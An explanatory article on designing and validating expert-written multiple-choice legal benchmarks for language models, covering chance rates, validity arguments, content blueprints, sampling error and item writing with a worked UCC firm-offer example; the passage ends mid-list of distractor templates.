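# Expert-written multiple-choice legal benchmarks for language models: how questions are designed and checked

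## What is a legal multiple-choice benchmark, and what does a score on it claim to show?

A legal multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions about law, each with a short list of possible answers, used to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers compare a model's answers with an answer list that lawyers wrote or approved, and publish the percentage that match. A computer can do the marking once the answer list exists, which is partly why public legal exams have become the default stand-in for legal reasoning ability, as *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) observes.

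A score of 80% shows only that the model's answers matched the answer key on four out of five questions. That the model "knows the law" is an inference from this result, and most of the work in a careful benchmark (citing the statute, bringing in a second reviewer, writing down reasons) goes into making that inference more reliable.

### The parts of a question

Li, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *LexEval*, a Chinese benchmark of 14,150 questions, print a conveniently short example. The question, in English translation, is what Article 645 of China's civil code provides. The options, slightly shortened, are:

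- A: the rights and duties of the parties to an auction, and its procedure, follow the relevant laws and regulations
- B: after a divorce, if one parent supports the children directly, the other pays some or all of the maintenance
- C: a party to a contract may, if the other party consents, transfer its rights and duties to someone else
- D: owners may recover lost property

Testing specialists call the question the stem. In longer examples, the stem also includes the facts of a case. Option A is the key, the option the benchmark counts as correct. B, C and D are distractors, wrong options that should attract someone who lacks the knowledge being tested. The stem, the options and any attached records together make up an item.

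None of B, C or D is obviously bad law. They read like rules from elsewhere in the code, so a lawyer who knows Chinese family and contract law well, but not the article numbers, has little basis for ruling them out. The item tests memory of which rule is in which article, so Li and colleagues classify it under "Memorization", the first of six levels of ability in their scheme. The other five are understanding, inference, discrimination (judging legal material against set criteria), writing legal texts, and ethics.

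### Accuracy and the chance rate

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the answer key. Interpreting it requires knowing the chance rate, which is the expected score from random guessing. The chance rate is 25% for questions with four options and one correct option, and 50% for yes-or-no questions.

Some items have more than one correct option. In another LexEval example, on how the age of criminal responsibility has changed in Chinese law, the key is "BC", and a model that answers only B scores zero. If any non-empty set of the four options can be the key and only an exact match counts, there are 15 possible answers (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, minus the empty one), so a random guess is correct about 6.7% of the time.

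GPT-4, the best model overall in Li and colleagues' tests, scored 35.4% on the task that contains the Article 645 item and 14.0% on the task about changes in the law. The 14.0% score is about twice the 6.7% expected from guessing, although it would be below chance if the guessing rate were 25%.

A score can be roughly corrected for guessing. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. Its score is then s = k + (1 − k)c, where c is the chance rate, so k = (s − c)/(1 − c). GPT-4's 35.4% falls to about 14% if every item in that task has one correct answer, as the published example does. The 14.0% score falls to about 8%. These are only rough estimates, because real models do not guess blindly and may discard implausible options or favour one letter.

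Benchmark makers can also lower the chance rate by adding answer options. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) takes exam questions that present several statements and ask which are true, and turns combinations of those statements into options. This allows it to offer 4, 8, 16 or 32 options per question, which lowers the chance rate from 25% to about 3%.

### Where the questions come from

There are four usual sources, and large benchmarks tend to mix them.

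Building questions from older datasets takes the least work. For a task on identifying criminal charges, Li and colleagues took case descriptions from a 2018 Chinese legal AI competition, used the recorded charge as the correct answer, and picked other charges at random as the wrong options, or distractors. Past professional and university exams have better distractors, because examiners wrote them to separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. But many of these exams are public, so their questions may already be in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination.

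Where neither source covers a topic, benchmark makers pay legal experts to write new items, or have a language model draft all or part of each item and ask lawyers to check the result. ChatGPT wrote wrong answer options for three LexEval tasks, including reading comprehension, and legal experts then reviewed the questions.

LegalBench (2023), an American-led project, collects 162 tasks from 40 contributors, mostly lawyers, law professors and others who work in law. The contributors proposed some of the tasks, and others were converted from earlier datasets. Many are not multiple-choice questions in the usual sense. In one, for example, the model reads a description of some evidence and answers yes or no to whether it is hearsay.

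LexEval draws on all four sources, if ChatGPT's distractors count as one. It is known partly for its expert-written material. The task list in Li and colleagues includes about 11,400 items that don't require the model to write text. About 6,100 of these come from older datasets, 4,800 from experts and 500 from China's national bar examination.

LEXam is almost purely an examination benchmark. Fan and colleagues took 340 law exams given at the University of Zurich between 2016 and 2023 and built 4,696 multiple-choice items from them, alongside 2,841 questions that call for a written answer. The exams held only 398 multiple-choice and 363 true-or-false questions, and Fan and colleagues recombined the statements in these to reach the larger number.

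Benchmarks in other fields also mix items from different sources. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 specialists review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Handwritten items appeared in 43.3%, items from earlier benchmarks in 42.6%, human exams and other existing material in 38.2%, and model-generated items in 31.2%. Only a third of the benchmarks relied on a single source.

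### Statutes, rulings and jurisdictions

A legal answer key, unlike one in mathematics, is correct only for a particular date and jurisdiction, meaning the territory or court system whose law applies. The same sale or accident can have different legal results on two sides of a border.

Jurisdictions also differ in how much of their law comes from statutes and how much from court decisions. Statute law consists of rules enacted by a legislature, such as a civil code with numbered articles, and case law consists of rules that courts lay down in deciding disputes and that later courts follow. Every modern system has both. According to Fan and colleagues, common-law countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia rely on case law, while most of continental Europe and Latin America, and parts of Asia, rely mainly on codes.

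Whether a legal system relies on codes or precedent determines what a benchmark item can look like. The Article 645 item relies on a provision of China's code. An English item on the same subject might depend on what a court once held about an auctioneer's hammer, and its writer would have to check that no later court had departed from the ruling. Li and colleagues say that LexEval's tasks mainly cover statute law and that models may perform differently where precedent dominates. Even a perfect score on LexEval would therefore show performance only on Chinese law, most of it statutory.

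### What makes a reading of the score valid

People who build tests for schools and professions have argued about such inferences for most of a century, and their vocabulary fits language models well. The usual starting point is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (American Educational Research Association, American Psychological Association and National Council on Measurement in Education, 2014). It defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. A test's construct is the ability its makers want to measure.

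On this definition, nobody can validate a benchmark once and for all. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, insisted that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and not to the test. For example, the same scores on the task with the Article 645 item are decent evidence about whether a model can match article numbers to their contents, weak evidence about whether it understands Chinese contract law, and close to no evidence about whether it could advise a bidder in an auction dispute.

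One of the two main ways Messick named in which a score can be misread is construct underrepresentation, in which the test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. Multiple-choice legal questions are prone to this because the question writer has already selected the relevant facts for the stem and narrowed the possible conclusions to the options. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, add that a model can reach a legally correct answer through invalid reasoning, which can't be detected from the chosen letter alone. Some benchmark makers limit in advance what they claim a score shows. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) uses four-option questions for foundational concepts, definitions, principles and classifications, and tests the full range of legal skills with questions that require written answers.

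The other threat is that the score depends on something outside the construct. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant variance, and it can lower scores as well as raise them. In LexEval, ChatLaw-13B, a model built for legal work, scored 0.0% on a thousand-item task about the contents of articles of Chinese law, where random guessing would have scored about 25%. LexEval does not explain the zero, but the most likely cause is that the model answered in a form that the scoring program could not match to a single letter. If so, the score does not measure the model's legal knowledge.

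Scores can also be too high because some questions can be answered without the legal knowledge they are meant to test. In an item from the same benchmark on predicting sentences, a man steals an unlocked electric scooter worth 2,800 yuan, and the options are 0–10 years, 10–25 years, 25–80 years, life imprisonment and death. A test-taker could choose the first without knowing the Chinese criminal code, although the task as a whole was harder, and GPT-4 scored 53.7%. Messick also counted familiarity with the test material as a source of unearned marks, such as when some candidates already know a reading passage. Contamination, where a model's training data includes the test material, is a larger-scale version of the same problem.

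He acknowledged that the boundary between relevant and irrelevant is sometimes open to argument. LexEval's items on finding a similar past case average 4,502 characters, more than some of the tested models could take in. When an item was too long for a model, Li and colleagues cut text from the middle. Lawyers have to read long judgments, so handling long texts is arguably part of legal ability. But a wrong answer shouldn't count against a model's legal ability if the fact it needed was in the missing text.

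Most benchmark makers do not discuss these matters thoroughly. Bean and colleagues broke each benchmark into the phenomenon its makers want to measure, the task used to measure it, the metric and the final claim. Of the articles they reviewed, 78.2% defined the phenomenon, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Evidence or argument for validity appeared in 53.4%, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since agreement was only moderate on the 46 articles that two people reviewed, but the last would still be low if it were off by several points.

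Li and colleagues, like some others, gave no error bars, saying that rerunning so many models would be expensive. But the error that comes from having a limited number of questions can be estimated without rerunning the models. For a score of 35.4% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. On the same task, two sizes of the Qwen model scored 38.6% and 38.9%, a gap too small to show which is better.

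### From "chose option B" to "can answer legal questions"

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposed treating the interpretation of a score as an argument. The evaluator writes down every step from the raw response to the conclusion, then asks what supports each one. There are four kinds of step: scoring, generalization from the sample of tasks, extrapolation beyond the test, and decision. For a legal item, it helps to divide scoring into smaller steps.

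| Step in the argument | What has to be true | Practices that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose B | The scoring program read the answer correctly | A fixed answer format; checks on the program |
| B is correct | The law supports B and no other option | Careful wording; a recorded statute or ruling; written reasons; several rounds of review; a further expert's decision where reviewers disagree; audits of published keys |
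| The model chose B because it knew the law | Clues, luck and memory of the item do not explain the choice | Plausible distractors; a stated chance rate; new or unpublished items |
| It would do as well on similar questions | The items are a fair and large enough sample | A plan of how many items each area of law receives; error bars |
| It can answer legal questions in practice | Choosing an option draws on the same ability as legal work | Comparison with written answers and real cases |

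Checking by lawyers helps most with the second row. It can also help with the third, when a reviewer notices that the options reveal the answer, and with the fourth, when experts decide what the test should cover. It helps very little with the last. Even if a panel of professors confirmed that Article 645 concerns auctions, the item would still test memory.

The fourth row is easy to overlook because an average hides it. GPT-4's headline score on LexEval, 52.4%, is the unweighted mean of its results on all 23 tasks reported by Li and colleagues. The reading comprehension task, with 100 items, therefore counts as much as the task on the contents of articles, with 1,000. A different weighting would be equally defensible and would give a different score. The mean also combines accuracy scores with four results that measure how much a written answer overlaps with a reference text.

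There is now some direct evidence on the last row. Han and colleagues gave 28 models and model settings 861 exam questions from four countries and 276 prompts built from real Chinese judgments, each asking for an argument for or against the court's position. Across the models, the two sets of scores had a strong correlation of 0.817, so differences in exam score account for about two thirds of the variation in case score. The two scores can still rank a pair of models differently. DeepSeek R1 beat DeepSeek V3.2 by 5.7 points on the exams but trailed it by 1.5 on the cases. The evidence is indirect for multiple choice, because a language model graded the exam answers on a five-point scale for their legal substance, not for a letter. On the case prompts, its marks for individual answers agreed only weakly with those of two practising lawyers, with a correlation of 0.312. Han and colleagues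 warn against treating a high score as competence to advise clients or decide cases.

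## Which areas of law should the questions cover, and in what proportions?

A benchmark can only sample a country's law, and a model's average score depends on the sample. A model that knows contract law well and tax law badly will score well if most of the questions are about contracts. Test designers therefore set the proportions in advance with a blueprint, a table that specifies how many questions cover each area of law and each skill.

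### Building a blueprint

Designers start by choosing a classification of law. *LegalBench.PT* (Canaverde, Pires and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Portuguese law, uses five main areas: public law, private law, a mixed public-private group, public international law and EU law. It then divides public and private law into fields such as tax, property and family law. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares China, California and Germany, which makes classification harder because their rules differ in terminology and structure. It uses five domains (contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law) and identifies 55 legal problems that all three systems have to solve.

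Splitting areas into issues like this prevents a quota of 100 contract questions from going almost entirely to one popular topic, such as late delivery. Designers then make a table of issues and skills, in which each cell combines one of each, such as "calculate a time limit in contract law". Finally, they decide how many questions each cell should have.

### LexEval's six levels and its rule of even spread

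Li and colleagues organised LexEval mainly by skill. They adapted their six levels from Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that teachers use to sort learning goals, starting with remembering facts. Adding up the items in their 23 tasks gives these totals:

| Level | What the model has to do | Tasks | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Recall legal concepts, the contents of articles and changes in the law | 3 | 1,800 |
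| Understanding | Pick out facts, people and legal relationships from a text | 5 | 1,900 |
| Logic inference | Work out a charge, an applicable article, a penalty, a sum or a deadline | 6 | 4,400 |
| Discrimination | Find the most similar past case; spot errors in a legal document | 2 | 800 |
| Generation | Write summaries, judicial analyses, translations and exam answers | 4 | 2,750 |
| Ethic | Recognise bias, immoral conduct and breaches of privacy | 3 | 2,500 |

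Inference has more than five times as many items as discrimination. Li and colleagues set a minimum of 100 items per task but don't otherwise explain the proportions.

They told their annotators to spread items as evenly as possible over criminal, civil and administrative law, and also over causes of action, the types of case that the Chinese legal system recognises. These two instructions can conflict. If civil law had 400 causes of action and administrative law had 100, one item per cause would give civil law four times as many items, while equal totals for the two branches would give each administrative cause four times as many items as each civil one. Yang and colleagues balanced their items by issue, writing seven sets of facts for each of their 55 issues, so a domain with more issues gets more items.

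The instruction also applied only to newly written items, which make up ten of LexEval's 23 tasks. Li and colleagues say they tried to balance causes of action in the older material too, but the choice of source still affected the mix. Three inference tasks, with 1,000 items each, come from a 2018 collection of criminal cases. They account for 3,000 of the 4,400 inference items, so a poor inference score might reflect weakness in criminal law rather than in inference. A blueprint that listed the number of items for each combination of legal area and skill would have shown this overlap. Li and colleagues publish no item counts by area of law, so an outsider can't easily correct for it.

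### Even or representative?

An even spread of questions across areas of law helps to make a dataset comprehensive, but it is usually unrepresentative of legal work because courts and law firms don't handle equal amounts of each kind of law. The LexEval guidelines, however, state that an even spread helps to keep the dataset "comprehensive and representative".

Equal quotas are better for comparing areas. For example, a benchmark might have 519 items on property and succession (the law of inheritance), and a model might have a true accuracy of about 80% in both. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about 19 percentage points if 502 items are on property and 17 on succession, but about 7 points if the items are split evenly.

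Quotas weighted by practice are better for claims about legal work, such as "this model correctly answers 80% of the questions that a working lawyer meets". They require data on what lawyers do and a choice of which data to use. The best source for the United States is a 2019 survey by the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), the non-profit body that writes licensing exams for lawyers. In NCBE's *Phase 2 Report of the Testing Task Force*, 23% of respondents spend at least 5% of their time on commercial law, compared with 15% for family law. But family law takes up more of the average respondent's time, 5.8% compared with 3.1% for commercial law, apparently because the lawyers who practise it are more specialised.

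Suppose a model scores 90% on commercial law and 70% on family law. Its average is 82% if the two areas are weighted by the number of lawyers who practise them, 77% if they are weighted by practice time, and 80% if they are weighted equally. The number of lawyers and practice time don't measure how many clients each area has or how much a mistake would harm them, which might matter more in a chatbot for the public.

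Benchmark makers can get most of the benefit of both designs by writing equal numbers of items for each field and applying practice weights only when they compute the average. If w is the weight of a field and s is the model's score in it, the overall score is the sum of w × s over all fields, with the weights adding to 1. Anyone who prefers other weights can recompute the average from the published field scores. The drawback is that experts have to write as many items for a rare field as for a common one.

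### How the US bar examination sets its quotas

NCBE's survey was a practice analysis, a study of what people in a profession do. Exam designers use these studies to justify the content of a licensing test. Of the 14,846 usable respondents, about a fifth had been licensed for three years or less, and the rest had worked with or supervised such lawyers. The US has no national register of lawyers from which to draw a random sample, so NCBE invited everyone eligible. The respondents resembled the profession in race and, for most states, location, but women were overrepresented.

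To keep the survey short, NCBE gave each respondent only part of it. About 4,300 people rated how important 77 areas of knowledge are for a new lawyer. NCBE's guideline was to consider an area for the exam if at least half of the new lawyers or at least half of the experienced lawyers rated it moderately or highly important. Strictly applied, the guideline would have kept 27 of the 77 areas.

NCBE did not intend to apply it strictly, because an average can hide which lawyers need the knowledge. Employment law had a mean rating of 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 3, but lawyers in at least six of 15 types of practice gave it low ratings. Personal property law averaged 1.5, but family, real estate and inheritance lawyers rated it highly. NCBE suggested that these differences might justify leaving out employment law and keeping personal property law. It also warned that people tend to overrate the importance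 of knowledge, and planned to link each area to tasks that new lawyers perform. A committee later recommended how broadly and deeply to test each subject (NCBE, 2023).

The resulting exam, the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, began in July 2026, and NCBE expects most US jurisdictions to adopt it by July 2028 (*About the NextGen UBE*). NCBE's *NextGen UBE Blueprint* (2025) sets 120 standalone multiple-choice questions, worth 49% of the score, with about 15 on each of eight subjects: business associations, civil procedure, constitutional law, contracts, criminal law, evidence, real property and torts. Sets of questions that share a scenario make up another 21% of the score, and longer practical tasks make up 30%. These test seven skills, including legal research, client counselling and negotiation. The shared-scenario sets don't divide the subjects equally.

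The US exam doesn't weight its standalone questions by practice. The survey informed the choice of subjects, but contracts and constitutional law get about the same number of questions, even though 42% of respondents practise in contracts, more than in any other area. Each subject also has too few questions to allow much comparison between subjects. NCBE is trying out 20 of the 120 questions for future use and doesn't score them, which leaves 12 or 13 scored questions per subject. For a candidate who gets 80% of them right, the margin of error on one subject would be about 22 percentage points. NCBE reports only one overall score, from 500 to 750, which makes sense for a licensing decision. Benchmark makers who publish a score for each field need many more questions per field.

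### How LegalBench.PT got its proportions

The 4,723 items in LegalBench.PT cover 31 fields very unevenly, from 502 in property law to 3 in labour procedure. Fourteen fields have more than 200 items each, while eleven have fewer than 60. Canaverde and colleagues did not set these numbers as quotas. They collected 341 law exams from the University of Lisbon and had a language model turn the written questions and model answers into items that a computer could mark. A long model answer usually produced several items and a short one only one or two, as the figures for seven of the fields suggest:

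| Field | Exam exercises | Items | Items per exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 34 | 502 | 14.8 |
| Family | 34 | 220 | 6.5 |
| Constitutional | 58 | 206 | 3.6 |
| Public international | 72 | 212 | 2.9 |
| Competition | 12 | 175 | 14.6 |
| Succession | 1 | 17 | 17.0 |
| Labour procedure | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

Property and family law started with the same number of exercises, but property ended up with more than twice as many items. Property's 10.6% share of the benchmark partly reflects how long the Lisbon examiners' model answers were. LEXam has a similar weakness because Fan and colleagues kept every question from the 116 courses they included, so its mix of subjects depends on what Zurich taught and how its professors set exams.

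Uneven numbers of questions matter most when someone combines the fields into one score. Suppose a model gets 90% of the 502 property questions right and 40% of the 17 succession questions. Pooling all 519 questions gives (0.90 × 502 + 0.40 × 17) ÷ 519, or 88.4%. Averaging the two fields equally gives 65%. The pooled score almost completely hides the model's poor performance in succession law.

The choice of weighting changes which model comes first in the published results. Canaverde and colleagues weight by number of items and report 85.4% for GPT-4o and 85.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A plain average of the 31 field scores reverses the order, with 85.7% for Claude and 85.2% for GPT-4o. Claude leads on that average because it scores much higher in transportation, succession and insolvency law, which together have only 80 items. Neither ranking is reliable, so it seems sensible to treat the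 two models as tied.

### How many items does a field need?

If a model answers a share p of n independent items correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy this gives:

- 20 items: 17.5 points either way
- 100 items: 7.8 points
- 500 items: 3.5 points

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. If Canaverde and colleagues had been able to divide their 4,723 items equally, each field would have had about 152 items and a margin of error of 6.4 points. That would be enough to find a serious weakness in a field, but not to tell which of two good models is better.

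A field score based on very few items is very unreliable. In labour procedure, which has three items, GPT-4o scored 66.7% and Llama 3.1 405B scored 33.3%, a difference of one question. Canaverde and colleagues say that the four fields with fewer than 20 items are too small for a comprehensive evaluation, but they kept them partly to help later researchers.

The formula also applies only when the items are independent, and in legal benchmarks they often aren't. Writing a good set of facts takes a lot of work, so benchmark makers tend to ask several questions about each one. A single mistake about the facts, or about the rule that governs them, may then lead a model to get all of those questions wrong. All 17 succession items in LegalBench.PT come from a single exam exercise, so even the wide margin for 17 independent items would be too narrow.

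CrossLex has 6,149 items based on 385 sets of facts, or about 16 per set. Statisticians estimate the effective number of items, meaning the number of independent items that would carry the same information, as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r). Here m is the number of items per group and r is the correlation between results on two items from the same group. For a model with 80% accuracy, three illustrative values of r give:

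| Correlation within a group (r) | Effective number of items | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,149 | 1.0 point |
| 0.2 | about 1,540 | 2.0 points |
| 1 | 385 | 4.0 points |

Even 385 may overstate the sample size, because there are seven sets of facts for each legal issue. An estimate of how a model would do on new legal issues would be based on a sample of only 55 issues.

The recombined statements in LEXam cause the same problem. They yield about six multiple-choice items for each original exam question, so a model that misjudges one statement can get several items wrong. Fan and colleagues estimate standard errors by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the score on many random samples of the items. When items share facts or statements, each sample should include or exclude whole groups, because sampling items one by one makes the error bars too small.

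### What gets no questions at all

Benchmarks omit some areas of law, often because nobody had suitable material. The mixed public-private group in LegalBench.PT contains only competition law, because Canaverde and colleagues found no usable exams for its other fields. LexEval's 1,000 items on the contents of articles draw only on China's criminal law and civil code, so a high score on them is not evidence that a model knows other areas, such as administrative law.

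LexEval focuses on statutes, and its larger gap is case law. A lawyer in a precedent-based system has to work out which part of an old ruling binds a later court, and whether a new case differs enough that the ruling doesn't apply. LexEval's task on finding similar cases comes closest to this, but it only tests whether a model can pick the most relevant case. A blueprint for English or American law would need separate columns for these skills, because adding questions on LexEval's six levels would not cover them.

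Designers also leave out some skills on purpose. Canaverde and colleagues removed questions that cited laws or articles by number, partly because legislation changes often. LexEval has a whole task for such questions, which treats remembering article numbers as part of knowing the law, so the two benchmarks' memory scores aren't comparable. Both kinds of benchmark tend to omit unsettled points of law, since these rarely have one defensible answer.

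NCBE tests some subjects that it doesn't expect candidates to have memorised by supplying the relevant statutes or cases. Until February 2028, every exam includes such questions on family law and on trusts and estates, which are not among the eight subjects in the standalone questions. From July 2028 family law becomes a ninth subject, which candidates will have to know. Benchmark makers could also supply the law when they test rare fields. Asking the same question with and without the statute would help to show whether a model doesn't know the rule or can't apply it.

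## How is a question written so that exactly one answer is right?

A blueprint might call for 20 questions on contract formation. For each one, the writer, usually a lawyer, chooses a rule, invents a dispute and drafts answer options of which only one is correct. This is hard because a good lawyer can argue for almost any option when the question leaves out a relevant fact.

The most detailed advice for legal items comes from two NCBE staff members who worked on the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam. Their advice to law teachers, published by Case and Donahue in *Developing High-Quality Multiple-Choice Questions for Assessment in Legal Education*, suggests most of this sequence:

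1. Pick one legal point that matters in practice.
2. Put every fact on which the rule depends into the stem.
3. State the jurisdiction and the date of the law.
4. Ask one question that an expert could answer without seeing the options.
5. Write the key.
6. Write each distractor from a specific legal mistake.

Case and Donahue don't list jurisdiction and date, presumably because exam candidates already know which law the exam tests. For a language model, the item or the prompt has to state which law applies.

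The same two examiners, Case and Donahue, recommend a "who cares" test for choosing the legal point in *The One-Page Guide to Writing Multiple-Choice Questions* (2008). One item that fails the test concerns a woman who persuades a friend to steal a coat that turns out to be her own birthday present. Case and Donahue doubt that anyone would prosecute her. They also advise against questions that a reader could answer from a single paragraph of a textbook. LexEval's item on Article 645 would fail by that standard, but Li and colleagues wanted to test memory.

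### A worked example: the firm offer

Under general American contract law, a person who makes an offer can withdraw it before the other side accepts. They can do so even after promising to keep the offer open, unless the other side gave something, called consideration, in return for that promise.

Section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states enact in their own versions, makes an exception for "firm offers". The D.C. Council publishes the District of Columbia's version. The exception applies when a merchant offers to buy or sell goods in a signed record and promises in that record to hold the offer open. The merchant then can't withdraw the offer for lack of consideration during the time stated, up to three months. If the promise is on a form that the other side supplied, the merchant must sign that clause separately.

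A first draft of an item on this rule might read:

> On 1 March a seller offered a buyer ten office chairs for $400 and promised to keep the offer open until 1 August. On 1 May the seller told the buyer that the offer no longer stood. On 10 May the buyer accepted. Which of the following is correct?

Suppose one option is "There is a contract, because the seller could not yet withdraw the offer" and another is "There is no contract, because the buyer gave nothing in return for the promise". Both are defensible unless the question states who the seller is and how the promise was made. The first is right if the seller is a dealer who made the promise in a signed letter. The second is right if the seller is a retired accountant clearing out a home office, because section 2-205 doesn't apply. The second is also right if a dealer made the promise by telephone, because oral firm offers remain revocable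 even in trades that customarily rely on them, according to the official comment on the section.

A writer who notices that the question doesn't say whether the seller is a merchant may try to fix this in the options, with "Yes, if the seller is a merchant" and "No, unless the seller is a merchant", but both can be true at once. Case and Donahue rule out conditions and new facts in the options. They also advise against asking "Which of the following is correct?", because nobody can answer it without reading the options.

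A better version is:

> Apply the law of the District of Columbia as in force on 1 December 2026. On 1 March a furniture dealer posted a signed letter to a buyer, offering ten office chairs for $400 and promising to keep the offer open until 1 August. The buyer paid nothing for this promise. On 1 May the dealer told the buyer that the offer no longer stood. On 10 May the buyer told the dealer that she accepted it. Is the dealer bound to sell her the chairs?
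>
> - A: No, because the buyer gave nothing in return for the promise.
> - B: No, because a promise to keep an offer open for over three months is void.
> - C: Yes, because the dealer could not withdraw the offer before 1 August.
> - D: Yes, because the dealer could not withdraw the offer for three months.

The key is D. Removing any of several facts would let a reader defend another option:

| Fact in the stem | What a reader could assume without it | Option that becomes defensible |
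|---|---|---|
| The seller is a furniture dealer | A private person is selling | A |
| The dealer signed a letter | The promise was oral | A |
| The letter is the dealer's own | The promise was on the buyer's form, and the dealer did not sign it separately | A |
| The buyer paid nothing | The buyer paid for the promise, so it lasts as long as the parties agreed | C |

The price is below $500 because section 2-201 of the code generally requires written evidence of the contract for sales of $500 or more. If that rule applied, a reader could argue about whether the dealer's letter is enough.

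Each distractor is based on a particular mistake. Test-takers would choose A if they applied the general rule on consideration and missed the exception for merchants. They would choose B if they treated the three-month limit as a condition, so that a longer promise fails altogether. According to the official comment, though, a longer promise still binds the merchant for the first three months. They would choose C if they enforced the promise as stated and ignored the limit.

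Someone who ignores the limit would still answer a plain yes-or-no question correctly, because the dealer tried to withdraw after only two months. The options here include reasons, which separate people who apply the limit from those who ignore it. A writer could also add a second item in which the dealer withdraws on 1 July and the buyer accepts on 10 July. The correct answer is then no, and someone who ignores the limit gets it wrong.

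B and D both mention three months, which is still a weakness because a reader who had never heard of the limit could guess that one exists.

The right answer can depend on the state, despite the uniform code. New York has a separate statute, section 5-1109 of its General Obligations Law, that can make a private person's signed written offer irrevocable without payment. Leaving out the word "dealer" in a New York question could therefore make C defensible instead of A.

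The date matters too, because the wording of the law can change. New York's section 2-205 required a "signed writing" until 3 June 2026, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-205*. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Firm Offers* (2026), requires a "signed record", which also covers electronic documents. The District of Columbia changed its wording in 2024, but the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-205* still had "signed writing" in December 2024. A signed letter on paper satisfies both versions, but if the dealer had sent an email, the answer might depend on which wording applied and on other laws about electronic documents.

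Facts can also go missing when a benchmark maker splits an exam into separate questions. Law exams often ask several questions about one case, adding a new assumption with each. When Canaverde and colleagues split up such exams, they included the shared facts and all earlier assumptions with each question.

### Choosing words

Under the LexEval guidelines by Li and colleagues, annotators should use legal terms consistently and check them in legal dictionaries and glossaries. If a statute defines a term, that definition should take priority. The Uniform Commercial Code, for example, defines "merchant" and "signed" more broadly than ordinary speech does. A university buying desks can count as a merchant. According to the official comment on section 2-205, a handwritten note on the writer's letterhead that confirms a firm offer can count as signed without a signature at the end. The everyday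 meaning of "consideration", careful thought, doesn't help a reader understand the legal term. "Furniture dealer" and "signed letter" are safer in a stem because they fit both the legal and the everyday sense.

A technical term in an option can make a question test vocabulary instead of law. In one of Case and Donahue's sample items, a state legislature passes a budget law with a provision that cuts off a named professor's salary. In the original version, the correct option is that this violates the "bill of attainder clause". In the edited version, it is that the provision punishes the professor without trial, so a reader who understands the principle but has forgotten the term can still answer. If the aim is to test whether a model knows the term, a separate item should do that.

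Inconsistent wording can also reveal the key. If the stem of the chair item and the key both used "withdraw", while the distractors used "revoke" or "rescind", a reader could find the key by matching the words, without knowing the rule. Testing specialists call this a clang association. *Haladyna (2002)*, an online copy of a well-known list of item-writing rules, includes it along with grammatical mismatches, absurd options and words such as "always" and "never", which tend to mark an option as wrong.

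Translation adds false equivalents, which are words that look like counterparts but differ in law. Several examples in LexEval's English paper have this problem. It doesn't affect the scores, because the benchmark itself is in Chinese. In one example, a man named Zhao invites Ma to an address to take drugs, which Zhao supplies. The keyed answer is that Zhao subjected Ma to "illegal detention", but nothing in the English text suggests that Ma couldn't leave. The Chinese term was most likely the one for illegally giving people a place to take drugs, which is a different crime. In an item on prejudice, the keyed answer includes the statement "People with long hair have short sight". This is probably a Chinese saying that belittles women's judgment, but the English reads as a claim about eyesight.

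An accurate dictionary entry may not help when legal systems divide a problem differently. Yang and colleagues give the example of a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In California the minor may be able to cancel the contract. In China its validity may depend on a guardian's ratification, and in Germany on a legal representative's consent or later approval. Calling all three contracts "voidable" would erase the difference that the item should test, because a voidable contract is valid until someone cancels it. Yang and colleagues therefore built CrossLex around shared legal problems.

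Lawyers who check questions find wording problems fairly often. A practising lawyer reviewed 33 items that a language model had written for Canaverde and colleagues, and five needed better legal terms or clearer phrasing. In Korea, Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) had a law professor check terms in *CALRK-Bench* such as "date of constitutional decision", because that date can determine which version of the law applies to an item.

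### Where wrong answers come from

The distractors largely determine how hard an item is. Case and Donahue illustrate this by asking which city is the largest. Chicago is easy to pick from a list with Amesville, Bridgeport, Davenport and Omaha, and much harder to pick from one with Austin, Baltimore, Dallas and Philadelphia.

LexEval draws distractors at random from other labels for its tasks on criminal charges, legal elements, applicable articles and similar cases. This method takes the least effort and produces thousands of items quickly, but some distractors are so unrelated to the facts that no one would choose them, and others may happen to be correct. In one published example, police catch a man trying to steal an electric tricycle, and the options are "property infringement crime", "assembly for disturbances crime", "theft crime" and "embezzlement crime". Nobody needs legal training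 to reject the second option, and the first, at least in English, also describes theft.

Experts wrote the options for LexEval's fact-verification and legal-calculation tasks. An expert can write an incorrect option that matches a particular error, such as counting a time limit from the wrong day. Li and colleagues asked for correct and incorrect options, but their published instructions don't require a reason for each incorrect one.

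LexEval's scores don't show how much the method of choosing distractors matters, because the tasks differ in other ways. With three worked examples in the prompt, InternLM-7B, a small model, scored 75.8% on charges and 23.4% on similar cases, which both had random distractors. It scored 34.5% on calculation, which had expert-written ones.

For CrossLex, Yang and colleagues wrote templates of common errors for each legal issue before a language model drafted any options. For a question about the 16-year-old under California law, the templates might produce distractors like these:

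- **Reversed outcome:** the minor has no right to cancel.
- **Swapped jurisdiction:** the contract has no effect until a guardian ratifies it, which is closer to the Chinese rule.
- **Overgeneralised rule:** every contract that a minor makes is void.
- **Confused citation:** the conclusion is right, but the supporting authority is wrong.

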